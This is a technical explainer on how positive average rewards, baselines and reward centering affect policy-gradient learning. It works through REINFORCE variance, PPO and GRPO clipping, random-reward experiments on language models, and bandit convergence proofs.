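# How a positive average reward skews policy-gradient learning toward frequent rewards, and what reward centering does about it

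## Policy gradients, baselines and three meanings of bias

Policy-gradient methods are algorithms for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy-gradient method represents the agent's behaviour as adjustable probabilities of taking each action and, after each trial, makes the action just taken more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Engineers have used these methods to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models.

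When most rewards are positive, almost every trial strengthens whatever the agent did, and common actions get strengthened most often. This seems to create a difficulty, which practitioners describe as a bias toward frequent rewards. The usual remedy is to subtract an average from the reward. One version, reward centering, subtracts an estimate of the average reward per step from every reward before the algorithm computes anything else. Whether this corrects an error depends on the meaning of "bias", because the word covers several different faults.

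### An assistant with two rewards

Suppose a language model earns 1 point for answering a mathematics question in the requested format and a further 10 points if the solution is correct. Early in training, 90% of its answers have the right format but a wrong solution, 2% have both right, and 8% have neither. The format reward is dense, meaning that many answers earn it (92 in 100), while the solution reward is sparse (2 in 100). The average reward is 1.12 points per answer, of which 0.92 comes from the format reward.

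The assistant's policy gives the probability of each action (the answer) in each state (the question). A softmax policy is computed from a numerical preference for each action. The exponential of each preference is divided by the total of the exponentials, so that the probabilities sum to one. Adding 1,000 to every preference doesn't change the policy, because only the differences between preferences matter. To keep the arithmetic short, the example treats the three kinds of answer as three actions and ignores differences between questions.

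In many tasks, an action can affect rewards that arrive many steps later. The agent then tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from a given step onward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can reduce the weight of later rewards. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. An episodic problem, such as a game of chess, ends in a terminal state, and its length can depend on the policy. A continuing problem never ends, so discounting keeps its return finite. For example, with γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

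The value of a state is the policy's expected return from that state, and the advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds that value. In language-model training, "advantage" usually means a response's reward after subtracting a baseline and normalising.

Sampling is on-policy when the policy being trained generates the actions it learns from, and off-policy when another policy, such as an older copy of the same model, generates them.

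### The REINFORCE update

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the update on which most later policy-gradient methods build. After an action a and a reward r, the parameters θ of the policy change by

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ ln π(a)

Here α is a positive step size and π(a) is the probability the policy gave to the sampled action. The last factor is the score, the gradient of that action's log-probability, which points in the direction in parameter space that increases the action's probability fastest. The baseline is b, and the difference r − b is the effective reward. The update makes the sampled action more likely when the effective reward is positive and less likely when it is negative. Williams included the baseline in the original rule. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the rule's form, and the "OR" in it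 stands for "offset reinforcement", his term for the effective reward.

For tasks with many steps, the return from each step takes the place of r, and the baseline may depend on the state.

With a softmax policy, the score for the sampled action's preference is 1 − π(a), and the score for every other action's preference is minus that action's probability. A wrong answer in the right format, which has probability 0.90, therefore has a score of only 0.10 on its own preference, while a correct solution, with probability 0.02, has a score of 0.98. This difference partly offsets the advantage that common actions get from being sampled more often. In general, the score is ∇π(a)/π(a), and dividing by π(a) exactly cancels the frequency with which the action is sampled.

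### Why a constant drops out of the expected gradient

The policy gradient is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. Expected reward is the sum of π(a) r(a) over all actions, so its gradient is the sum of r(a) ∇π(a). Since ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ ln π(a), this sum is the average of r(a) ∇ ln π(a) over actions drawn from the policy, where ∇ ln π(a) is called the score. REINFORCE estimates this average from one sampled action or a batch of them.

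A baseline adds a second term to the average, −b times the average score. The average score is zero:

Σ π(a) ∇ ln π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇ 1 = 0

Probabilities always sum to one, so a parameter change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The expected update is therefore the same for every constant baseline b. Adding 5 to each reward is the same as lowering the baseline by 5, so it doesn't change the expected gradient either.

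Williams proved the general version for networks of random units. If all parameters share one step size, the expected update equals that step size times the gradient of expected reward, for any admissible baseline. If the step sizes are positive but unequal, the expected update is still in a direction that increases expected reward.

In the example, a softmax policy with no baseline at all has these expected changes, before multiplication by the step size:

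| Kind of answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Expected change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right format, wrong solution | 0.90 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.108 |
| Right format, right solution | 0.02 | 11 | +9.88 | +0.198 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0 | −1.12 | −0.090 |

The last column is each answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The softmax introduces this subtraction even though the rewards themselves are unadjusted. If the trainer adds 100 points to every answer's reward, the average also rises by 100, to 101.12, and the last column doesn't change.

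The preference for the common wrong answer falls in expectation, even though each such answer earns a positive reward and so raises its own preference, because the correct solutions lower it by more. In 100 typical answers, the 90 wrong answers in the right format each raise this preference by 0.10, for a total of 9. The two correct solutions each lower it by 9.9 (a reward of 11 times a probability of 0.90), for a total of 19.8. The remaining eight answers earn no reward and leave it unchanged. The net change is −10.8, or −0.108 per answer.

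The result is easy to miss, even for specialists. Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a compact version of the proof and extended it to delayed rewards. They also pointed to a 1998 analysis by Marbach and Tsitsiklis, who had said that any baseline other than the average reward introduces a bias that grows linearly with its distance from the average. The formula was correct, but Weaver and Tao observed that the coefficient multiplying this distance is a sum of average scores and is therefore zero, so there is no bias.

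### What the proof requires

Williams requires the baseline to be independent of the sampled action once the parameters and the input are fixed. It may vary from question to question, and it may be a running average of past rewards, provided that the current reward enters the average only after the update. If the trainer instead subtracted from each answer's reward the average reward for answers of its own kind (1 for the right format alone, 11 for a correct solution, 0 for neither), every effective reward would be zero and the assistant would learn nothing.

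The samples also have to be on-policy, because the proof weights each score by the current policy's own probability. Suppose the answers come from an older copy of the assistant that produced the right format with a wrong solution 80% of the time, got both right 2% of the time, and got neither right 18% of the time. For a softmax policy, the average score on each preference is now the old probability minus the current one, or −0.10, 0 and +0.10. Adding 1 to every reward shifts the expected update by those amounts, which pulls the assistant back toward its older copy. Trainers can bring the average scores back to zero by weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its old one.

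The last requirement is that adding a constant to each reward shifts every return by the same amount. This holds when each answer receives one reward. It also holds in a continuing problem with discount factor γ, where adding c to each reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. It can fail in an episodic task where the agent's actions affect the episode's length, because the constant is added more times in longer episodes.

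### Three faults under one name

In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average differs from the true value. A policy-gradient update is biased in this sense if its expected value differs from the gradient of the stated objective. Weaver and Tao describe how discounting causes such a bias when the objective is the long-run average reward. Giving later rewards less weight makes the gradient estimate less noisy but moves its average away from the true gradient. In a simulated task, a controller that pushes a puck across a plane toward a target trained best with a discount factor close to 1. They took this as a sign of significant bias at lower discount factors, but the baseline did not add to that bias.

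If the three requirements hold, the common claim about positive average rewards is therefore false if it means that they make the expected gradient wrong. A zero baseline and a baseline of 1.12 give the assistant the same expected gradient at any given policy. But a training run follows a particular sequence of samples rather than the expected gradient, and each update changes the policy that produces the next samples.

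This leaves room for misled learning, in which sampled updates lead the agent to a poor policy even though the expected gradient is correct at every policy. In the example, only the correct solutions, two in every hundred answers, push down the probability of the common wrong answer. A batch of 50 answers contains no correct solution about 36% of the time. With a zero baseline, every nonzero update from such a batch makes the common wrong answer more likely. Other batches compensate on average, but the policy may have changed by the time they arrive. A constant also changes the variance of individual updates, which the proof does not address.

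Williams recognised that a learning rule can move in the correct direction on average and still end with a poor policy. He cited the linear reward-inaction rule, a REINFORCE algorithm with a zero baseline, for two actions and rewards of 0 or 1. Its expected update always favours the better action. It is certain to settle on one action eventually, but always has some chance of settling on the worse one. He compared it to a random walk between two barriers that drifts toward one end and sometimes stops at the other. He expected similar behaviour from a single two-action unit with rewards that are always positive and no baseline. In that case, a baseline between the two rewards removes the problem because each update then favours the better action.

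It is less clear how far this carries over to other algorithms. The linear reward-inaction rule adjusts the action probability directly, whereas the assistant's update adjusts softmax preferences, and the two rules take different steps as the policy approaches certainty. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) found in *Beyond variance reduction* that two baselines with identical expected gradients and identical variance can still lead to different final policies. They prove that the natural policy gradient, which rescales each step according to how strongly the parameters affect the probabilities, can converge to the wrong action. For the ordinary update, they prove a favourable convergence result in a two-action problem. Whether learning is misled therefore depends on the update rule as well as the sign of the rewards, and each algorithm needs its own evidence.

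Bias can also mean that the objective has changed, which more samples cannot correct. The learning algorithm may find the best policy for a task that the designer did not intend. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points one step later. The best policy takes the 1 point if the discount factor is below 0.5 and waits if it is above 0.5. If the stated goal is to maximize discounted return, neither policy results from an error in gradient estimation, but a designer who cares about total reward would call the first one biased toward quick rewards. Adding a constant to each reward can cause the same problem when it changes some returns more than others, because the gradient can be exactly right for the new rewards and still lead to a policy that was worse under the old ones.

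## What a constant added to the reward does to each update

Any reward is the sum of the policy's average reward r̄ and the amount by which this particular reward differs from it. With no baseline, the REINFORCE update splits in the same way:

α r s = α (r − r̄) s + α r̄ s

The update rs is the sum of (r − r̄)s and r̄s, where r is the sampled action's reward, r̄ is the policy's average reward, and s is the score, ∇ ln π(a). The first term compares the sampled action's reward with the average, so it contains the information about which actions are better. When r̄ is positive, the second term makes the sampled action more likely regardless of its reward. Adding a constant c to every reward raises r and r̄ equally, so the first term stays the same and the second becomes (r̄ + c)s.

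The average score is zero, so the second part averages to zero as well. But it does change how widely the individual updates scatter. For a single parameter, and leaving out the step size, the variance of the update is

Var[(r + c) s] = Var[r s] + 2c E[r s²] + c² E[s²]

where E is the average over actions drawn from the policy. The last term grows with the square of the constant. The middle term is a cross term between the constant and the original rewards. When the rewards are positive, a positive constant increases the variance through both terms. A small negative constant, such as a baseline subtracted from the reward, makes the cross term negative and lowers the variance until the squared term catches up. Two baselines equally far above and below the lowest point of this curve give the same variance, which is how Chung and colleagues constructed their equal-variance pairs.

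### Two actions with unequal rewards

Suppose a softmax policy chooses action A with probability 0.98 and action B with probability 0.02. A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives a reward of 3, so the policy should move toward B. We can track its movement with the preference gap, which is B's preference (also called a logit) minus A's.

When the policy samples A, the score is 0.02 on A's preference and −0.02 on B's, so the gap changes by −0.04 times the effective reward. When it samples B, the score is 0.98 on B's preference and −0.98 on A's, so the gap changes by 1.96 times the effective reward. The table gives the changes in units of the step size. Its last column gives the number of draws a trainer must average to bring the standard deviation of the averaged update down to the size of its mean.

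| Rewards | Change after A | Change after B | Mean change | Variance | Draws to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1 and 3) | −0.04 | +5.88 | +0.0784 | 0.69 | 112 |
| Mean reward of 1.04 subtracted | +0.0016 | +3.84 | +0.0784 | 0.29 | 47 |
| 10 added to both | −0.44 | +25.48 | +0.0784 | 13.2 | 2,142 |

The mean change is the same in every row. The formula above gives a variance of 0.69 + 0.46c + 0.078c², so adding 10 to the reward raises the variance by 4.6 through the cross term and 7.8 through the squared term. The variance is lowest at c = −2.96, so subtracting the mean reward gives a lower variance than using no baseline, but not the lowest possible.

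With the original rewards, 98% of updates favour A, the worse action. The other 2% are 147 times as large, so they outweigh the rest on average. But as in the assistant example, a batch of 50 draws has a 0.36 probability of missing the rare action, and every such batch moves the policy toward A.

Subtracting the mean reward, 1.04, prevents this, because each A then has an effective reward of −0.04 and moves the policy slightly toward B. But this requires knowing the true mean. If a trainer estimates the mean from a batch of 50 As, the estimate is 1, so every effective reward is zero and the policy doesn't change.

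### How updates change the next samples

A run of As makes B rarer, which makes a longer run of As more likely. The size of this effect depends on the step size. Suppose the step size is 1 and the trainer updates the policy after every draw. With the original rewards, each A adds almost exactly 2 to the odds of A against B. Fifty As in a row take the odds from 49 to 1 to 149 to 1, and B's probability falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 150. The run itself also becomes more likely than it would be under a fixed policy:

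| Rewards | B's probability after 50 As in a row | Probability of such a run |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1 and 3) | 0.67% | 0.57 |
| Mean reward of 1.04 subtracted | 2.2% | 0.35 |
| 10 added to both | 0.08% | 0.86 |

The expected update still favours B at every policy along the way. But its size is proportional to the product of the two probabilities, so it shrinks as B becomes rare, from 0.0784 at the start to about 0.026 when B's probability is 1 in 150. The sample of B that would correct the policy then takes longer to appear.

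When that sample arrives, the correction can be large. At a step size of 1, a single B drawn at the start raises B's probability from 2% to 88%. Smaller steps weaken both effects. At a step size of 0.1, fifty As lower B's probability only to 1.7%, and a single B drawn at the start raises it to 3.5%.

Chung and colleagues call this loop a vicious cycle and attribute it to on-policy sampling, where bad updates produce worse policies, which then produce worse updates. The loop misleads learning, but not through statistical bias.

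### Old data and clipping

Some common changes to the update rule make the expected update depend on the constant. This is statistical bias, so collecting more samples doesn't remove it.

One such change is to reuse old data without correction. Suppose a trainer collects a large batch from the policy above and keeps updating on that batch alone. As long as the effective rewards are positive, they act as weights for imitating the batch, and training settles where each action's probability is proportional to its frequency in the batch times its reward. With rewards of 1 for A and 3 for B, B's probability ends at 0.06/1.04, or 5.8%. With 10 added to both rewards, it ends at 0.26/11.04, or 2.4%, barely above where it started. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward instead, A has a negative weight and B a positive one, so the policy keeps moving toward B.

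Weighting each sample by ρ, the ratio of the action's current probability to its old one, restores the correct expectation. The ratio can become very large, though, which makes the updates noisy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used successor to REINFORCE, therefore limits its influence. For each sample, PPO tries to increase

min(ρR, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) R)

where R is the effective reward, ε is often 0.2, and "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. A sample with a positive effective reward stops contributing once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and a sample with a negative one stops once its ratio falls below 0.8.

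Suppose the effective reward is +1 or −1 with equal probability, whichever action is taken, so the correct expected update is zero. A few updates after the trainer collected the data, B's probability has risen from 0.02 to 0.03, so every B in the batch has a ratio of 1.5. PPO drops the Bs with an effective reward of +1 but keeps those with −1. The As have a ratio of 0.99, so PPO keeps all of them, and their pushes cancel on average. The average push on the gap is therefore −0.029, toward A. If B's probability had instead fallen to 0.015, the lower limit would apply, PPO would drop the Bs with −1, and the average push would be +0.015, toward B.

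The upper limit never restrains A, because a probability cannot exceed one and so A's ratio cannot exceed 1/0.98, or about 1.02. Clipping upward moves therefore favours actions that were already common. In the other half of the example, the lower limit increases entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. Both effects agree with *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The paper points out that plain REINFORCE avoids this bias but is typically less stable and needs more samples.

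With clipping, a constant added to the rewards affects which limit applies. If the constant makes every effective reward positive, only the upper limit can apply. With B at 0.03, each further unit added to the rewards then shifts the expected update by −0.058, but would not shift it without clipping.

Clipping has no effect until the policy has moved away from the one that generated the data. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calculates that, for steps much smaller than the clipping range, clipping and the ratio ρ don't change the main term in the policy's average movement. The size of the bias therefore depends on how far the policy moves before the trainer collects new data.

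Removing the limits can cause a different problem. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that, with old data, tight clipping kept training stable but discarded much of the useful information in the data. When the ratio could range from 0 to 5, performance improved strongly at first and then collapsed. The paper traces the danger to samples with negative effective rewards, because the trainer keeps lowering their probability even though they come from a policy that is no longer in use.

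The algorithm in that experiment, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a variant of PPO for language models. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The subtraction cancels any constant added to every reward, so the constant doesn't affect GRPO's updates. However, GRPO's clipping can still produce a drift when the rewards vary.

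PPO usually uses a critic, a second network that estimates the value of each state. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) proves that PPO's gradient is zero when every action earns the same reward. In practice the policy oscillated, because the critic was inaccurate early in training, which made the estimated advantages nonzero. A penalty for moving away from the original model eventually pulled the policy back. The critic's errors don't necessarily average out of the update as a baseline would, because PPO's advantage estimates usually include the value of the next state, which depends on the action.

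### Training on random rewards

One way to test an update rule is to give it random rewards. If a coin toss gives each response a reward of 0 or 1, the reward is a constant ½ plus noise unrelated to the response. All policies earn the same on average, so the true gradient is zero, and any consistent change in the policy must come from the algorithm.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. They compared RLOO, REBEL, PPO and GRPO. RLOO is REINFORCE with a baseline equal to the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt, and REBEL approximates the natural policy gradient by solving a regression problem. Under both RLOO and REBEL, the model's accuracy stayed flat with random rewards and rose only when the rewards reflected correct answers. Under PPO and GRPO, random rewards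 raised or lowered accuracy considerably. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

Opposite results from two seeds could be chance, so they are weak evidence of a consistent bias. Oertell and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, which used no language model and had two actions that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted toward whichever action was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. The upper clipping limit would produce a drift in this direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cannot explain a drift when the rewards are independent of the actions, because the advantages in each group still sum to zero and no response is favoured.

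Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known figure for the size of the effect in a language model in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained the same Qwen model with GRPO and coin-toss rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy by 29.1 points. When every response received a reward of 0, nothing changed, as expected for a constant.

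Much of the gain may reflect a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers included Python code, which it could not run, and those answers were more often correct. Training on random rewards raised the share to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. A commentary, Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, estimates that the paper understated the starting accuracy by about 15 points, which would leave a gain of roughly 5 points for random rewards and 15 for correct ones.

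Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping. They removed it by switching it off in the code, enlarging the batch used for each update, or collecting fewer responses at a time. The last two changes leave one update per round of sampling, so the old and current policies are the same and clipping has no effect. None of these runs reproduced the steady rise over 650 steps. When repeated with other seeds, unclipped runs went up or down by chance, as one would expect from a zero average gradient and a feedback loop.

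Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute that explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. Using nearly the same settings but a different prompt, they found that accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens (the word fragments a language model generates one at a time). They calculated that the unclipped part of the training objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size difference doesn't settle the question, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages to zero, while a small correction in a consistent direction can accumulate over hundreds of updates.

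The two groups agree more about clipping's effect on the policy than about its effect on accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, which is consistent with clipping shifting the policy toward responses that were already likely. They also showed why trainers keep clipping. A Llama model trained without it improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 as its gradients exploded.

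Chen and colleagues note that Oertell's group, which found flat results for RLOO and REBEL, used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size, shorter responses and a different training set. A smaller learning rate slows any drift, so the published figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast between algorithms within Oertell's own experiments remains.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of bias, because it is not the reward in these experiments. Even if the average parameter change is zero, accuracy can rise on average when there is more room to improve than to get worse. Chen and colleagues calculate a similar effect on entropy for two actions. Without clipping, random rewards raise entropy on average if the more likely action has a probability above 0.824, and lower it if the policy is more balanced. This effect is proportional to the square of the step size, so it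 does not appear in the expected gradient.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show that the effect of random rewards depends heavily on the starting model. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, on arithmetic problems with random rewards. Across twelve versions from the later stage of its original training, the average change in accuracy ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Runs from the same version also varied widely. For the version with the largest average gain, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59.0% and 77.5%, while the other four accounted for little of the gain.

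In another test, Mao and colleagues gave two versions of the model the same responses and the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With the other set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The rewards and responses cannot explain these differences between the versions, so a rise in accuracy alone does not measure an algorithm's bias. The two-action experiment measures this bias better because it tracks the action probabilities directly.

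## When a low baseline makes the policy settle on the wrong action

A bandit is a task with one repeated choice and no later consequences, like the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 3. Researchers call its actions arms. If the samples come fresh from the current policy, a low baseline doesn't bias the gradient estimate, but it can still mislead learning, because a run of unlucky samples can make the policy settle on the wrong action and rarely or never leave it.

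A textbook experiment runs REINFORCE with and without a baseline on 2,000 random ten-armed bandits. The arms' true average rewards lie near +4, with a standard deviation of 1, and each arm's rewards vary around its average by about the same amount. The baseline is the average of all earlier rewards. Over 1,000 draws, removing the baseline substantially reduced how often the learner chose the best arm, at step sizes of both 0.1 and 0.4.

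The problem starts with the first draw, when each of the ten arms has a probability of 10%. Without a baseline, a reward of 4 at a step size of 0.4 raises the sampled arm's preference by 1.44 and lowers each of the others by 0.16. The sampled arm's probability jumps to 35%, whichever arm it is. With a baseline near 4, the effective reward is typically about 1.4 above or below zero, and roughly half of the early draws make the sampled arm less likely.

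This experiment's result has two possible explanations. Removing the baseline makes almost every effective reward positive, but it also raises the average squared effective reward from about 2 to about 18, which makes the updates much noisier. A run of 1,000 draws also can't show whether the slower learner would have recovered later.

### Equal variance, different learning

Chung and colleagues separated the two explanations with their equal-variance pairs of baselines. They made each pair by adding a fixed amount to the minimum-variance baseline and subtracting the same amount from it, recomputing that baseline after every update. The minimum-variance baseline is an average of the rewards, weighted by each action's probability times the squared length of its score.

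Their main example has three arms with fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The starting policy is unfavourable: it chooses the best arm 0.6% of the time, the second-best 11.9% and the worst 87.6%. The learner uses the natural policy gradient, which for a softmax policy changes only the sampled action's preference, by

α (r − b) / π(a)

Even when π(a) is close to 1, these steps still change the preference by about α(r − b), whereas the ordinary update's steps shrink toward zero.

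When Chung and colleagues set the baseline 0.5 below the minimum-variance baseline, the policy quickly became almost deterministic, and some of the 15 runs ended on the second-best arm. Some runs also failed with the minimum-variance baseline. All 15 runs reached the best arm when the baseline was 0.5 above the minimum-variance one, and they stayed fairly close to the path of the exact gradient. Every run also succeeded with the policy's average reward as the baseline, though some took a long time.

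A low baseline makes most effective rewards positive, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. This is called committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most effective rewards negative, so the policy becomes more likely to try other actions. It then takes longer to commit to good actions as well as bad ones, a trade-off that also arises with deliberate offsets in language-model training.

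In a second set of 40 runs per baseline, fewer runs failed when the starting policy gave the worst and second-best arms equal probabilities. From a uniform start, the minimum-variance and average-reward baselines both did very well, but some runs with the low baseline still settled on the wrong arm. Runs with the high baseline always found the best arm, although their rewards fluctuated more.

### How a policy can get trapped for good

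A policy can stay on the wrong arm permanently in an even simpler bandit, where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. The learner adjusts the log-odds of the better arm, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of choosing that arm. Under the natural gradient, drawing the better arm changes the log-odds by α(1 − b)/p, and drawing the worse arm changes them by αb/(1 − p).

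When b is negative, the second change is also negative. Drawing the worse arm therefore makes that arm more likely, even though it gives no reward. With a baseline of −1, each draw of the worse arm lowers the better arm's log-odds by at least α, so the better arm's probability shrinks exponentially during a run of these draws.

Chung and colleagues prove that, for any fixed negative baseline and fixed step size, the learner has a positive probability of drawing the worse arm forever. This probability is the product of the worse arm's probabilities at every draw. The product stays positive, despite having infinitely many factors below one, because the factors approach one quickly enough.

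For example, the table shows how the policy changes when the learner draws only the worse arm, under the natural gradient and the ordinary gradient. The baseline is −1, the step size is 0.5, and both arms are equally likely at the start.

| Bad draws in a row | Better arm's probability (natural) | Chance of the run (natural) | Better arm's probability (ordinary) | Chance of the run (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
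| 1 | 26.9% | 50% | 43.8% | 50% |
| 5 | 3.4% | 26% | 27.2% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 24% | 17.5% | 2.2% |

Under the natural gradient, the probability that the policy has not yet drawn the better arm levels off at about 24%, so there is about a 24% chance that it never will. Under the ordinary gradient, this probability falls to about 0.02% after 100 draws and approaches zero.

Chung and colleagues simulated 100 learners with a baseline of −1 for 200 draws at each of three step sizes. The policy settled on the worse arm in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest. Larger steps made the policy settle faster on either arm. Because a fixed share of runs never recovers, the expected loss compared with always choosing the better arm grows in proportion to the number of draws.

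In this bandit, the minimum-variance baseline is 1 − p, which removes the variance completely because both possible updates then equal α. Chung and colleagues added an offset ε to this baseline. The log-odds then change by α(1 − ε/p) after pulling the better arm and by α(1 + ε/(1 − p)) after pulling the worse one. Without the step-size factor, the variance is ε²/(p(1 − p)), which doesn't depend on the sign of ε.

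Chung and colleagues prove that the policy can settle on the worse arm when the offset is below −1. For offsets between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the better arm. With an offset of −0.5, drawing the worse arm lowers its probability whenever p, the better arm's probability, is below 0.5, so repeated draws of the worse arm can't keep making that arm more likely. For offsets of 1 or more, they show that the better arm's log-odds eventually exceed any given level, but not that they stay above it.

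The result therefore distinguishes an offset of −2 from one of +2 despite their equal variance, but it doesn't establish that every high baseline leads to the right arm. Even within the safe range, a low offset can let a single draw of the worse arm undo a long period of progress. With an offset of −0.5 and p at 0.99, such a draw lowers the log-odds by 49 times the step size.

### When the minimum-variance baseline fails

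In the two-armed bandit, the minimum-variance baseline is the safest choice. But for a three-armed bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient with this baseline can settle permanently on the second arm, even from a uniform start, while a baseline with higher variance leads to the best arm with probability one.

The successful baseline, called a gap baseline, lies between the best reward and the second-best. With a baseline of 0.85, only the best arm has a positive effective reward, so drawing any arm makes the best arm more likely.

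The minimum-variance baseline starts at 0.57, the average of the three rewards, so a draw of the second arm has an effective reward of +0.13. As the second arm becomes more likely, its score shrinks and its reward counts for less in the minimum-variance average. The weight moves equally to the other two arms, whose rewards average 0.5. The baseline therefore falls just when it needs to rise:

| Baseline | Second arm's effective reward at the start | Second arm's effective reward when it is almost certain |
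|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Policy's average reward | +0.13 | Close to 0 |
| Gap baseline of 0.85 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The proof shows that permanent failure is possible but does not establish that it is common. In the simulations, the minimum-variance baseline did very well from this same uniform start. The gap baseline is also hard to use in practice, because choosing it requires knowing roughly the rewards of the best and second-best actions. The proof also assumes that each action always gives the same reward.

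Chung and colleagues argue that as learning progresses, the policy's average reward usually lies above the minimum-variance baseline. As high-reward actions become common, their scores (the gradients of their log-probabilities) shrink, so they get less weight in the average that defines the minimum-variance baseline. This gives a reason other than low variance for the usual practice of using the average reward as the baseline.

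Sampling from a different policy and correcting for the difference can also prevent permanent failure. Chung and colleagues prove that the natural gradient then converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline, provided that every arm's chance of selection stays above a minimum. This minimum may shrink over time, but it must do so more slowly than one over the square root of the number of draws. The learner can meet this condition by, for example, making a fixed share of its choices uniformly at random. The correction adds variance when the policy is close to uniform, but reduces it when the policy puts almost all its probability on one arm, which is when the learner would otherwise get stuck.

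### How quickly a policy commits

With a softmax policy, positive rewards and no baseline, the natural gradient can settle on a suboptimal action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting the policy's true average reward makes the policy converge to the best action with probability one. The remaining shortfall in reward then decreases in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates.

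The explanation uses a measure called the committal rate. Suppose the learner draws the same action a every time. The chance of drawing any other action is 1 − π(a). The committal rate is the largest power κ for which t^κ (1 − π(a)) stays bounded as the number of steps t grows. If the chance of drawing another action falls as 1/t², the committal rate is 2. If it falls exponentially, the rate is infinite.

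A rate of 1 separates safe commitment from dangerous commitment. If the remaining probability at draw t is 1/(t + 1)², the chance of never drawing another action is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2

If the probability of drawing a different action on draw t is 1/(t + 1), the chance of drawing only the first action for T draws is 1/(T + 1), which approaches zero as T grows. A policy whose probability of drawing other actions shrinks this slowly will therefore eventually draw one, but a policy where it shrinks faster might not.

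Without a baseline, the natural gradient has an infinite committal rate because each repetition of an action raises its preference by a similar amount, so the total probability of the other actions falls exponentially. With the average-reward baseline, the rate is 1. As the action becomes almost certain, the policy's average reward approaches the action's own reward, so the reward minus the baseline approaches zero and the preference grows only logarithmically.

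When a better action is sampled and becomes more likely, the average reward rises. Once the average exceeds the old action's reward, sampling the old action makes that action less likely. With a constant baseline below the old action's reward, sampling the old action keeps making it more likely.

*The Role of Baselines* also shows that lower variance cannot be the whole explanation. As some action's probability approaches zero, the variance of the natural-gradient update grows without limit, with or without the baseline. The baseline may still reduce the variance at a given policy, but convergence does not require the variance to stay bounded.

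The theorem requires the learner to know its true average reward, which a trainer usually has to estimate. When rewards are noisy, the step size in the proof also depends on the true average reward of the sampled action. The later paper *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls the baseline unrealistic for this reason.

Convergence can also be slow even when it is guaranteed. In one simulation in *The Role of Baselines*, the best of 20 actions had an average reward of 0.97 and the second-best had 0.95. The policy began with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best, and each reward was about 3 points above or below the action's average. Even with the correct baseline, the policy's average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million updates before the policy moved to the best action.

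### Ordinary gradients recover eventually

The permanent failures above occur only with the natural gradient. Chung and colleagues prove that in a two-armed bandit, the ordinary policy gradient converges to the better arm with any bounded baseline, provided the step sizes decrease at a suitable rate.

Mei and colleagues extend this to any finite number of actions and a small constant step size, with no baseline. The policy converges to the best action with probability one, provided no two actions have the same average reward. They point out that the usual argument for the algorithm's "robust convergence properties", as the textbook description calls them, only shows that it converges to a point where the gradient is zero. Any policy that always chooses the same action meets that condition, even if that action is the worst one.

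The proof relies on two effects of the softmax. The updates become less noisy as the policy approaches certainty, so the step size doesn't have to decrease to control the noise. No action's probability can fall faster than in proportion to 1/t, so the learner tries every action infinitely often.

*Small steps no more* (2025) proves convergence for any constant step size, however large. The learner can't draw a single action forever, because each repetition raises that action's preference by an amount proportional to 1 − π(a), and these increases become too small to eliminate the alternatives. With two actions, the learner therefore samples both infinitely often, and the expected gradient eventually outweighs the noise. The paper extends the argument to more actions.

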